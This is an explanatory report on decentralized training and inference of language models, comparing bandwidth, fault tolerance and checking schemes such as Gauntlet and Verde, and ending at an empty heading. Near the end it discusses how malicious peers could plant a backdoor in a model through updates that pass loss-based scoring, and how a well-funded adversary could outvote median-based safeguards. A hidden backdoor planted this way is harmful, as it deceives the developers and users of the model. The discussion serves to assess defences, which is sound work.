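Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that the memory requirement is the main flaw of full-copy training. Cruz, whose employer Macrocosmos develops a rival method, points out that a Covenant-72B node costs about $50 an hour to rent, so hardly anyone can join a run that is formally open to everybody. Cruz adds that one such node could in principle train the model alone, and the network only makes training faster. That is true, but at 40 seconds per step a single node would need about three and a half years to process 1.1 trillion tokens.

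The alternative is pipeline parallelism over the internet, in which each node holds a few consecutive layers. Its traffic is harder to reduce because activations must pass between nodes many times within each step, even if copies of the model rarely synchronize.

Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B by splitting its layers into seven groups, called stages, and putting the stages on different machines, with several machines holding copies of each. Separate programs called trainers, which held no parameters, sent each piece of text through one machine per stage and back. Trainers picked faster machines more often and skipped any that did not respond.

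Pluralis's hundredfold compression leaves about 51 numbers per token to cross each boundary between stages. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens at 32 bits per number, that comes to 0.8 megabytes. A 60-megabit uplink sends this data in about a tenth of a second, which is less time than a machine needs to compute it.

Machines that hold the same stage also end up with different parameters, since each takes its own training steps. Every 20 steps they average 5% of their parameters, a different 5% each time, so they cover the whole stage once every 400 steps. They keep computing while they average, and apply the result at most about three steps late.

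Avraham and colleagues estimate that a contributor needs at least 113 megabits per second, about 73 for the averaging and 40 for the activations, which flow for as long as the machine is working. In simulations, contributors with 200 megabits per second completed most of their exchanges at every latency up to 120 milliseconds, but those with 50 or 100 failed more often. The 60-megabit home uplink that handles the activations comfortably is therefore too slow to carry the averaging as well.

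The run lasted 40 days and processed 500 billion tokens. It used 330 nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, or about 15 times a day. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, 63% of the throughput of a conventional H100 cluster with the same computing capacity, and the model learned almost as well as a centrally trained one. The scale was small, since the 8.6-billion-parameter model needs about an eighth as much arithmetic per token as Covenant-72B. But the run is the strongest evidence that people with single consumer cards can help train a language model.

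In tests with a one-billion-parameter model, training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered fully once the failing machines were gone. A run can carry on if 15% of its participants quit, because the threshold counts only the machines that remain. The harm comes from machines that keep computing but miss the averaging, because their copies of the stage drift away from the others and trainers still send work to them. Slow or throttled links would cause this. Pluralis's software therefore shuts down any machine that misses two of its last three averaging rounds.

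A newcomer waits almost seven hours before its work fully counts. It downloads a saved copy of its stage, which is usually out of date, and spends 400 steps absorbing the others' averages without doing any work for the run. For another 100 steps it processes text, but the others ignore its parameters. Each step takes about 49 seconds. A Tor relay or mining machine that drops out for a minute faces no such delay when it returns, although a rejoining Pluralis machine with a recent enough copy could also skip the wait.

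### Orion-100B

Macrocosmos has tried the same approach at a much larger scale. Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, split into 16 stages with three copies of each, on 48 separate A100 accelerators. A modified model design cut the activations at each stage boundary 64-fold, from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. Cruz reports that during the training phases the network ran at about 65% of the speed of the same accelerators in one place. The phases lasted 100 minutes on average, with 22 minutes of synchronization after each, so the overall speed was probably closer to 53%.

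The run was a test of the system and produced no usable model. Macrocosmos stopped it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. It completed 28 cycles of about ten steps each, whereas a full training run takes hundreds of thousands of steps. At 9,000 tokens per second, Orion would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did. Macrocosmos rented all 48 accelerators in five American data centres, with upload speeds of around 850 megabits per second, and no strangers took part, although Cruz calls the infrastructure globally distributed. In an earlier attempt, in June 2025, the company opened a 15-billion-parameter run to everyone, but it failed almost immediately under the load and deliberate attacks.

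Cruz expects that synchronizing every 100 steps instead of every ten would raise the share of time spent training from 82% to 98%, with no loss of quality. Lidin and colleagues disagree about the quality, noting that INTELLECT-1's 100-step rounds made its model worse. Cruz also presents Orion as cheaper to join, since 16 rented A100s cost about $20 an hour. Allowing for model size, however, Orion does about as much work per dollar as Covenant-72B. Three copies of Orion's model, at $60 an hour in total, process 9,000 tokens per second with 100 billion parameters, and one Covenant-72B node at $50 an hour processes about 9,800 tokens per second with 72 billion.

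Larger models are easier to split in one respect. Doubling the number of activations per token doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computing within each stage, so each machine spends longer computing for every byte it sends. Avraham and colleagues therefore argue that their method will suit larger models better than small ones. But if a stage no longer fits in a machine's memory, engineers must add stages, and in Pluralis's design each stage adds two round trips between trainer and machine. With seven stages and a delay of 100 milliseconds per round trip, every piece of text spends 1.4 seconds in transit. Pluralis runs many trainers at once so that the machines can process other text in the meantime.

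Splitting the model also makes it possible to lose part of it. In a full-copy run, one surviving node is enough to preserve everything. In a split run, every stage needs a survivor. If a share x of the machines vanishes at once, chosen at random, and each of S stages has m copies, the chance that every stage survives is

(1 − x^m)^S

With three copies of each of Orion's 16 stages, the chance that every stage keeps at least one copy is 98% if a tenth of the machines vanish, but only 12% if half do. With 12 copies of each stage, it would stay above 99% even if half the machines vanished. Saved copies of each stage also help a great deal, provided that someone reliable keeps them.

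### The services that stay central

Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B with special nodes under its own control. Contributors downloaded their starting parameters from the company's cloud storage, and a single server called the Authorizer decided who could join, checked their software and assigned them to a stage. Contributors could hold only the middle stages, while Pluralis ran the first and last on machines it rented. Pluralis machines also did all the averaging, because a volunteer who dropped out midway would have left everyone without an average for part of the stage. Avraham and colleagues write that this run "was not decentralized", though machines did find one another through a distributed hash table, as BitTorrent users do. The company plans to eventually remove the special nodes.

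Covenant-72B depended less on its developer and more on an outside company. Each peer uploaded its messages to its own storage at Cloudflare, an American internet company, and the other peers downloaded them from there. Peers added up the messages themselves, without a central server. But a validator running Gauntlet chose whose messages to include, and the training text was also in cloud storage. Cloudflare could have stopped the exchange by closing the accounts, at least until the peers agreed on other storage. They would have had many providers to choose from, since two gigabytes per round is a modest amount of data.

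Luo and colleagues explain why developers keep making this choice. Universities and companies put their machines behind firewalls that block incoming connections, mobile connections change their addresses, and few contributors want to reconfigure their routers. Direct links between strangers are unreliable as a result, but nearly any machine can connect outwards to a cloud server. They recommend keeping the official copy of the model on a server, and they tested this design with two small models across several universities. BitTorrent copes with the same obstacles, but it can ignore a user whom nobody can reach.

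### How much of the synchronization objection is left

Bitdeer describes training as a process in which every accelerator must synchronize before any can take the next step. That still holds within a node, where the eight B200s of a Covenant-72B peer are as tightly coupled as accelerators in any data centre, but it no longer holds between nodes. If a peer disappears, the network loses at most 20 minutes of that peer's work and the others continue. Around 24 peers were usually competing for at most 20 places, so a substitute was often available.

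The developers' efficiency figures need some care, because they measure different things.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Reported efficiency | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 82% | Share of time a node spends computing |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 94.5% | Share of time a node spends computing |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 63% | Tokens per unit of computing capacity, relative to an H100 cluster |
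| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 65% | Speed during training phases, relative to the same chips in one place |

None of the figures includes the replica penalty, and only Pluralis's accounts for departures and idle hardware. Losses of this kind are still tolerable, because a network that wastes half its computing power needs twice the hardware, whereas the naive method would have needed connections thousands of times faster.

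The traffic is still heavy compared with mining. A Covenant-72B node sends and receives about 112 gigabytes an hour. If its accelerators drew 2.5 kilowatts each, as Nvidia plans for the newer Rubin, that would be 5.6 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. The data-centre accelerator in the earlier comparison exchanged 770 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, for a larger model, and a bitcoin miner exchanged 56 kilobytes. Low-communication training has therefore narrowed the gap considerably, but the node still moves about 100,000 times as much data as the miner for the same electricity. A Pluralis-8B contributor moves more per kilowatt-hour than the Covenant-72B node. At the estimated 40 megabits per second each way for activations alone, a graphics card drawing half a kilowatt would exchange about 72 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour.

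BitTorrent users routinely move that much data. These runs differ from the older networks in how long the data can wait. Covenant-72B's peers could use much slower links by training longer between exchanges, with some loss of quality. With rounds of 300 steps instead of 30, a peer would have more than three hours to send two gigabytes and fetch 37, which a 30-megabit connection could manage if the exchange overlapped with the computing. Pluralis's contributors cannot do this, because their graphics cards run out of work within seconds if the activations stop arriving.

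## AI work that divides almost as easily as mining

The runs described so far were almost entirely pretraining, in which a model learns from scratch by predicting text. AI developers also use their accelerators to answer users' questions, train existing models further, produce training data and run tests. This work requires much less communication between machines. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) describes inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, as "embarrassingly parallel and communication-free". That is nearly true when the whole model fits on one machine, but much less so when the model must be split across several.

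### What each kind of work exchanges

In the table, hyperparameters are the settings developers choose before a training run, such as the size of each step. Synthetic data is training text written by another model.

| Work | What a machine receives and sends | How late results may arrive | Cost of losing one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, whole model on one machine | A question and an answer, usually a few kilobytes | Seconds for a chat, hours for a batch of documents | The answers in progress |
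| Attempts at problems, for reinforcement learning | New parameters every round, and finished attempts | A few training steps | Its unfinished attempts |
| Synthetic data | Prompts and finished texts | Any time before training starts | Its unfinished texts |
| Evaluation | Test questions and answers | Until someone needs the score | Its unfinished questions |
| Hyperparameter search | A list of settings and a score | Until the search ends or its next round starts | One trial, back to its last saved copy |

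Suppose a machine answers 32 users at once, writing 50 tokens a second for each at about four bytes per token. It sends about 23 megabytes an hour, some 140 times as much as a bitcoin miner but only about one five-thousandth of a Covenant-72B node's traffic. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Prime Intellect's engineers spread inference over hundreds of accelerators using the standard software for coordinating many machines, total speed soon stopped growing. When they ran the machines as separate servers with no coordination between them, speed rose in proportion to the number of machines.

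Some very large models can fit on one machine. Kryś and colleagues point out that an Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. That memory allows about six bits per parameter, so the owner needs a compressed copy.

Synthetic data can tolerate the longest delay between being generated and being used in training. For the first stage of INTELLECT-3's training, Senghaas and colleagues used worked solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written for other organizations' public datasets. The machines that generated these solutions had finished before the training run began.

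Evaluation divides just as easily, because each test question is a separate job. However, scores can vary with the hardware. When Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on five computer clusters for *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, one model's score on a mathematics test varied by up to 8%. A developer who spread a test over strangers' assorted machines would add this variation to the result.

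The same researchers also searched for the best setting for how randomly a model picks its next token, trying 11 values on nine models and three sets of problems. At their usual number of repeats, this comes to about 218,000 independent answers. A search over training settings is harder to spread out, because each trial is a training run. A trial with a small model fits on one machine, but a trial at frontier scale needs a tightly coupled cluster.

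### Reinforcement learning with late results

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Most of the computing can go into generating the attempts. In the synchronous version, the machines generate a batch of attempts, stop while the model trains on them, and start again with the updated parameters. In the asynchronous version, generation and training overlap.

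INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained in 2025, is the main test of the asynchronous version on strangers' machines. A central cluster did all the training, and a changing group of outside machines, the workers, wrote the attempts (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*).

1. The cluster sent out the current parameters, a 62-gigabyte file, through a set of relay servers. The broadcast took 14 minutes on average.
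2. Each worker loaded the parameters and wrote attempts at mathematics and programming problems. The software chose the problems, so that workers couldn't pick easy ones. A round needed 4,096 attempts, 16 at each of 256 problems.
3. The worker gave each attempt one point if it was right and none if it was wrong, with a deduction for missing a requested length, and uploaded the file.
4. Separate machines checked the uploads for cheating.
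5. The cluster compared each attempt's score with those of the other attempts at the same problem, and trained on the differences. If four of the 16 attempts were right, the average was 0.25, so a right answer counted as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 had the same score, there was nothing to learn, and the cluster asked for more attempts at other problems.
6. While the cluster trained, the workers went on writing with the parameters they had.

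The attempts therefore came from a model at least two rounds out of date. In one experiment, a full batch of checked attempts was ready 36 minutes after the cluster began broadcasting parameters. In another, with longer answers, it took 43 minutes. The cluster took 21 or 22 minutes to train on a batch, so a delay of two rounds was about enough to keep it busy.

Late attempts do less harm than late gradients, because a correct solution to a mathematics problem is still correct if a slightly older model wrote it. Prime Intellect tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with delays of up to four steps, and the model improved as fast as it did without any delay. INTELLECT-2 has about 21 times as many parameters, so the test is weaker evidence for a model of that size.

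### The workers of INTELLECT-2

Epoch AI puts the number of nodes at more than 800, but they probably had far fewer owners. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name or online handle. That list may be incomplete, and at least one person on it appears to be an author of their report.

According to *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect's post announcing the run, a machine with four consumer graphics cards (RTX 3090s) was enough to join. Prime Intellect planned to give slower machines problems with shorter answers so that all the workers would finish at about the same time.

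The workers supplied four to 4.5 times as much computing as the central cluster, or about 80% of the total. Kryś and colleagues give a much higher ratio for reinforcement learning in general, up to 1,000 passes through the model for each update, but they count passes rather than the amount of computing. A model makes one small pass for each token it writes, while training handles all the tokens of an answer in a single pass. Writing an answer takes only about a third as many arithmetic operations as training on it. Epoch AI explains that writing still occupies an accelerator for longer, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory. The workers also write answers that are later discarded, which raises their share further.

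Losing a worker did the run little harm. The cluster published the number of the earliest round that still lacked attempts, and workers looked it up and wrote attempts for that round. If a worker dropped out, the others wrote the missing attempts. Losing half the workers would have made the cluster wait longer for each batch, but the model would have learned the same things from it.

The traffic was heavier than the phrase "communication-free" suggests. A worker that fetched every update downloaded 62 gigabytes about every 22 minutes, or about 170 gigabytes an hour. That is more than a Covenant-72B node sends and receives in an hour, even though the model here was less than half the size. Uploads were much smaller. At 6,000 tokens per attempt, all the attempts in a round come to about 100 megabytes, excluding the data used to check for cheating.

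The broadcast figures imply a download speed of about 590 megabits per second. A home line of 100 megabits per second would take 83 minutes to download each copy of the parameters, and the cluster would finish almost four more rounds in that time. The download alone would put a worker on that line close to the longest delay that Prime Intellect tested. The worker could still have contributed if the cluster had accepted older attempts or released new parameters less often.

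INTELLECT-2 also depended on central infrastructure, despite its 800 nodes. The training cluster, the relay servers and the service that assigned work were all on Prime Intellect's side of the system, and the run would have stopped without them. Jaghouar and colleagues considered letting workers pass the parameters to one another, as BitTorrent users do with files, but decided against it partly because workers would have seen one another's internet addresses and could have attacked one another.

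### Did the model get better?

Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained heavily with reinforcement learning. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA-Diamond tests science, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Test (% correct) | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
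| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

The largest gain is less than the 3.3 points that each of AIME 2024's 30 questions is worth. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that repeating a test of this size with different random choices changed models' scores by 5 to 15 points. INTELLECT-2's score doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions, so Prime Intellect must have averaged several attempts, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Kryś and colleagues write that the model "seems to underperform" QwQ-32B, citing Hochlehnert and colleagues' benchmarking. The model also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was one of Prime Intellect's training goals.

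Kryś and colleagues leave open whether the decentralized method explains INTELLECT-2's modest result, but there is good reason to doubt it. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested small models that other groups had trained conventionally with reinforcement learning, from starting models that already reasoned well, and also found little or no significant gain. Prime Intellect explains its result in much the same way, and adds that a better starting model or better problems would help. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that strangers' machines can supply most of the computing for a reinforcement-learning run, but it does little to show that such a run produces a better model.

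### INTELLECT-3 went back to one cluster

Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, was larger, with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. The company built it on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Senghaas and colleagues trained it over two months on a single cluster of 512 H200 accelerators in 64 machines, connected by links of 400 gigabits per second. The reinforcement learning was still asynchronous and used a later version of the same software.

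One reason for the change may be the size of the parameter file, which is 212 gigabytes for INTELLECT-3 at 16 bits per number. One of the cluster's links could carry that in about four seconds, while the average connection in INTELLECT-2 would have taken 48 minutes. Another may be that the first stage was ordinary training on finished examples, which requires constant synchronization.

INTELLECT-3's training problems were also more demanding than INTELLECT-2's. INTELLECT-2's workers ran programs written by the model on their own machines, with safeguards that Jaghouar and colleagues consider adequate only for simple exercises. INTELLECT-3 was trained on real software projects, for which Prime Intellect kept more than 20,000 prepared environments on its own servers. Its simpler programming exercises alone used over 4,000 isolated test machines at once. A network of strangers would have to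 reproduce this infrastructure too. Epoch AI thinks INTELLECT-3's success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs, but the run tested none of the difficulties of training on strangers' machines.

### When the model doesn't fit

A model too large for any one participant's machine can still run across several. Each machine holds some of the layers, as in the pipeline training of Pluralis-8B, and every new token has to pass through all the machines in turn. BigScience's *Petals* is software that lets volunteers share a model in this way. Its slogan is "Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style".

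The resemblance to BitTorrent is limited. A downloader can collect pieces in any order from whoever has them, but a token must visit the machines in a fixed order, and the next token can't start until the last machine has finished. If N similar machines share the model, the time per token is

N × (C + D/B + L)

where C, D, B and L stand for computing time, data, bandwidth and latency, as before.

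Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, measured communication for a 30-billion-parameter model running on three machines and processing 32 texts at once. Each machine passed on 416 kilobytes per step, or 13 kilobytes per new token per text, about 3,000 times the size of the token itself. Communication took 17.8% of the time inside a data centre and 56.6% over the internet between Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

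Whether latency or bandwidth limits speed more depends on the number of texts processed at once. For a single text, a 60-megabit uplink sends the 13 kilobytes in under two milliseconds, so latency matters far more. If ten machines were 30 milliseconds apart, latency alone would limit them to about three tokens a second, however much bandwidth they had. With 32 texts, the same uplink would need about 55 milliseconds to send the data, so bandwidth would become the larger problem.

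BloomBee, a system built by Chen and colleagues, compresses the data and splits the batch so that a machine can compute one part while it sends another. Over 20-megabit links, the two techniques together raised the speed by 76%. BloomBee also leaves out machines whose slow connections would hold back the rest.

| System and model | Connections | Texts at once | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each text |
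|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, Llama 2 (70B) | Internet | 1 | up to 6 | up to 6 |
| Petals, Falcon (180B) | Internet | 1 | up to 4 | up to 4 |
| Petals, LLaMA (30B) | California, New Jersey and Canada | 32 | 89 | 2.8 |
| BloomBee, LLaMA (30B) | California, New Jersey and Canada | 32 | 108 | 3.4 |
| BloomBee, LLaMA (30B) | 20-megabit links, simulated | 32 | 67 | 2.1 |

BigScience considers its speeds sufficient for chatbots, which is reasonable for short replies but not for models that reason at length. INTELLECT-2 could use 10,000 tokens on one problem, which would take almost half an hour at six tokens a second. Chen and colleagues aim their system at work that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents. Generating synthetic data can also wait, and Prime Intellect split a model across machines in this way to generate it for its SYNTHETIC-2 project.

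Splitting the model also makes the work depend on particular machines again. If one of three machines disappears, all 32 texts stop, much as a Tor circuit breaks when it loses a relay. A Tor client can replace the relay with almost any other, but a replacement machine must hold the same layers and rebuild the intermediate results that the lost machine had stored for each text.

### How much AI computing is of this kind

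Bitcoin becomes a better comparison as developers use more of their computing for reinforcement learning and inference. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the workers' share of reinforcement learning computing to grow beyond 80%, because harder problems produce more failed attempts for each useful one. The amount of computing the largest companies devote to reinforcement learning is much less certain, since they seldom publish how they divide their computing among pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference.

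A simple sum gives an upper limit. If a developer spends a share R of its computing on reinforcement learning and a share I on inference, and INTELLECT-2's ratio holds, the share that divides easily is at most

0.8 × R + I

If reinforcement learning takes 10% of computing and inference takes 30%, then 38% of the total divides easily. If they take 30% and 40%, it is 64%. These shares are illustrations, not estimates, and the true figure would be lower wherever a model is too large for the participants' machines.

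A volunteer network would still depend on pretraining even if pretraining were only a small part of a large company's budget. Prime Intellect started both INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 with models that other companies had pretrained and published. Kryś and colleagues say such companies might stop publishing their models. Volunteers would then have to do the pretraining themselves.

### Copying a finished model

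Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them like any other file. At 100 megabits per second, INTELLECT-2 takes 83 minutes to download, and a 671-billion-parameter model stored at eight bits per number takes about 15 hours. During training, an 83-minute download would have left a worker almost four rounds behind, and the relay servers kept only the five latest versions. A download after publication has no deadline because the file never changes. The recipient can also check the file against a published hash, as INTELLECT-2's workers did with each update and BitTorrent users do with each piece.

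BitTorrent is therefore a much closer comparison for a finished model than for training one. People who cooperate on nothing else can share copies, and destroying one copy does not damage the others. A model also shares BitTorrent's weakness, since a file lasts only while somebody keeps it. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists only 25 downloads, apparently for the latest month.

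A copied model also stays as it was when its developers published it. In Prime Intellect's own measurements, INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on the AIME 2024 test in May 2025, and INTELLECT-3 had scored 90.8% by the end of the year. People with a copy of INTELLECT-2 can run it indefinitely, but matching INTELLECT-3 would take more training.

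## Checking work done by strangers

Training on an open network means accepting results from people nobody has vetted. Some of them will try to collect payment for work they haven't done. A hostile government can join too, because a network with no approved list of participants can't keep it out.

### What a check costs

Bitcoin's check takes by far the least computation. Finding a block took about 580 sextillion tries in November 2026, and confirming it takes one. A BitTorrent downloader can check a one-megabyte piece in a few milliseconds, but only because the publisher had the complete file and could hash it beforehand.

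Nobody knows the correct gradient beforehand, and a wrong one looks much like a right one, since both are long lists of small numbers. The obvious check is to recompute the gradient from the same data and parameters, which takes as much work as computing it the first time.

Two honest machines may get different results from the same calculation. As Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verde*, computers round decimal numbers after each operation, so the order of the operations affects the result. With 32-bit numbers, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million from 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. Different chips add in different orders, so their gradients differ slightly.

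### How Gauntlet scores an update

Gauntlet, the scoring scheme behind Covenant-72B, avoids this problem by testing whether a peer's update makes the model better, rather than whether the peer performed a prescribed calculation. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme and an earlier run that used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

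A computer called a validator does the scoring. It holds a current copy of the model, with parameters θ, and measures the loss L, the model's average error in predicting a sample of text D. It then applies a small fraction β of one peer's update Δ and measures the loss again:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

A positive score means the update reduced the error. The validator takes a fraction of a full step because a full step along a single peer's update is noisy and can make even honest work look harmful.

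On its own, this test would reward a peer for copying another peer's update. Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer its own text in every round, and the validator scores each update twice, once on a sample of the assigned text and once on a random sample. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on, so an honest peer should score higher on its assigned text than on the random sample. The numbers below are illustrative.

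| Peer | Score on assigned text | Score on random text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own text | 0.0060 | 0.0050 | Passes both tests |
| Copied another peer's update | 0.0049 | 0.0050 | Useful update, but fails the comparison |
| Sent random numbers | −0.0200 | −0.0210 | Passes the comparison, but raises the loss |

A single comparison can be wrong by chance, so in the 1.2-billion-parameter run the validator kept a running average of the results, which settles near zero for a copier.

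Loss scores also jump from one round to the next, even for a peer that does nothing differently, and a validator has no time to test every peer in every round. In the earlier run, the validator tested five peers at a time, ranked them against one another, and used the ranking to update a lasting rating for each. It calculated the ratings with OpenSkill, a method designed for multiplayer games, where players seldom all face one another.

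All peers also undergo checks that need less computation. The validator penalizes peers that upload late, use the wrong format, or hold a copy of the model that has fallen too far behind. In the earlier run, each failure cut part of the peer's score by a quarter, so five in a row left less than a quarter of that part. The validator multiplies the rating by the running average to get a final score, which determines a peer's pay and whether the network uses its updates. Pay rises with the square of the difference between a peer's score and the lowest score, to encourage an owner of ten accelerators to run one strong peer instead of ten weak ones.

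The last safeguard applies to updates the validator has accepted. Covenant-72B's software scaled each one relative to the group's median update size. If most updates had a size of about 1 and one had a size of 50, the software would shrink the large one until it counted about as much as the others.

Gauntlet takes much less computation than redoing the work. Measuring the loss requires only a forward pass, about a third of the arithmetic of training on the same text. A Covenant-72B peer trained on about 11.8 million tokens per round. If the validator measured the loss on 100 sequences of assigned text and 100 of random text, before and after applying the peer's update, it would process about 0.8 million tokens and use about 2% as much computation as the peer did. The number of sequences is an assumption, but Lidin and colleagues confirm in the Covenant-72B report that the samples were small.

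### What Gauntlet catches and misses

The 1.2-billion-parameter model is encouraging evidence that paying peers by score works with real strangers. After 20,000 rounds it did about as well as a conventionally trained model on three standard tests (both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, for example). Its loss fell faster than the conventional model's in the first half of the run, probably because some peers processed more text than the default to earn more.

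The evidence on sabotage is thinner. In simulations, the rating quickly distinguished a peer that processed twice the usual amount of text from a normal one, and marked down a peer that had fallen three rounds behind, but none of these peers was trying to cause harm. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that malicious peers may escape detection and that one very bad update could do damage before the validator reacts. They report that rescaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty or hostile peers, but give no figures.

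Rescaling limits the size of an update but doesn't change its direction. A stronger remedy is to combine the updates with a statistical method that ignores extreme values, such as the median. If five peers propose 1, 2, 2, 3 and −100 for the same parameter, the average is −18.4 and the median is 2. But this is hard to use with the compression that made Covenant-72B possible. Each peer sent only one value in 64, and different peers often chose different ones, so the median for most parameters would have been zero and the model would hardly have learned. The 2025 paper rejects the more sophisticated methods because many of them slow training down or add a lot of computation.

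A deeper problem is that the loss measures average performance on ordinary text, so an update could lower it and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. Arun and colleagues warn that a malicious participant could plant one. Ordinary text is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, so the developers would have to test the finished model separately, and they might not know what to look for.

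Gauntlet also needs every peer to hold the same complete model. In an early version, peers' copies could drift apart, and the validator couldn't tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from a different starting point. This problem is worse in runs that split a model across machines, because no single machine's output has a loss of its own. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) at Macrocosmos, the developer of Orion-100B, propose estimating each machine's contribution by scoring many different routes through the machines.

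Pluralis relied mainly on checking the software. Its Authorizer admitted only machines running an unmodified copy of the company's program, and gave each one a signed, short-lived credential to show to the other machines. This stops casual tampering but is weaker against a skilled attacker, who owns the machine running the program and may be able to fake the result of the check.

### Re-execution and cryptographic proof

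Other schemes test whether a machine did exactly the work it was given. Verde, which Arun and colleagues developed mostly at Gensyn, gives the same job to at least two providers and compares the results. If the results match, the client accepts the answer. If they differ, a referee with very little computing power determines which provider is wrong.

1. Each provider sends the referee hashes of 20 saved copies of the model, one for every 400 steps. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differ.
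2. The providers rerun those 400 steps and send 20 more hashes, one for every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 steps in dispute and send a hash for each, which identifies the step where they part ways.
3. They rerun that step and send hashes of its individual operations, such as matrix multiplications.
4. The referee carries out the first operation on which they disagree and rejects the provider whose answer is wrong.

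The providers rerun 421 steps in total, about 5% of the job, and the referee does a tiny share of the computing. The result is reliable as long as at least one provider is honest. If all of them cheat in the same way, there is no dispute and the client accepts a false answer.

Verde also requires honest machines to produce results that are identical to the last bit. Its software therefore forces every chip to perform additions in the same order, which made training a one-billion-parameter model take about 60% longer on an A100. Two providers at that speed use 3.2 times as much computing as one ordinary machine, so a decentralized run that used Verde throughout would need about three times the hardware. Its participants also could no longer experiment with their own settings, as participants in Gauntlet can.

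A cryptographic proof removes the need for a second provider. The worker produces a short proof that it ran a given program correctly, and anyone can check it quickly. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a model with 125 million parameters, proving a single forward pass took more than a minute, and proving one training step took about 15 minutes. At a ratio of 10,000, proving one 20-minute round of Covenant-72B would take the same machines about 139 days.

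| Check | Cost relative to the work | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin block | 1 part in 580 sextillion | The miner found a valid hash |
| Gauntlet | About 2% per peer tested (illustrative) | The update reduced the loss on sampled text |
| Verde | At least 100% extra, about 220% with matching arithmetic | The result is exact, if one provider is honest |
| Cryptographic proof | At least 10,000 times the work | The worker ran the stated program |

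Some networks instead use trusted hardware, where the chip certifies what software it is running. *HadAgent* (2026), a proposal for running AI agents on a blockchain, lists the crypto network Ritual as one of these and notes that such checks depend on trusting the hardware. According to the paper, cryptographic proofs require too much computation for large models. Nobody has yet found an exact check for training that takes little computation.

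### When a state joins

A government that infiltrates Bitcoin needs a majority of the computing power to do serious harm. If an attacker controls a share q of the hash rate, less than half, and is six blocks behind, the chance that it ever catches up is

(q / (1 − q))^6

The chance of success is 0.6% for an attacker with 30% of the network's computing power and about 30% for one with 45%. With half or more, success is certain in the long run. An outsider would have to match the whole network, about 965 EH/s in November 2026. That would take 4.8 million machines of the kind described earlier, drawing more than 14 gigawatts. The attacker could then reverse its own payments and keep other people's transactions out of the ledger, but only while it kept the machines running. It could not spend other people's coins, because every computer that keeps the ledger rejects invalid transactions.

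A state that runs Tor relays can link a user to a website only if it controls both the guard and the exit of the same circuit. With 10% of the selection weight in each position, it would see both ends of about 1% of circuits. Clients keep the same guard for months, so about one user in ten would be exposed, on one circuit in ten, while the rest would be safe until they changed guards. A tenth of Tor's capacity is about 150 gigabits per second, which a government could easily afford, though the directory authorities might notice so many new relays and remove them. The attack harms the privacy of some users, and the harm stops when the relays are gone.

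Distributed training is much cheaper to infiltrate at its present size. Covenant-72B's run lasted roughly 80 days, judging by its token count and the length of a round. At Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour per node, filling half of the 20 places for that long would have cost less than $1 million, before subtracting any crypto tokens the nodes earned. An adversary with half the places could also defeat the rescaling, because a median is reliable only when most of the group is honest.

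Infiltrators would first have to win those places by sending useful updates, so for much of the time they would be paying to improve the model. Runs with more peers would also cost more to infiltrate. But the harm would last longer than in the older networks, because a bad update stays in the model after the peer that sent it has gone. If the developers notice, they can return to an earlier saved copy, but they lose the training done since then. If they don't notice, later training may or may not gradually erase the change.

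### Who does the checking

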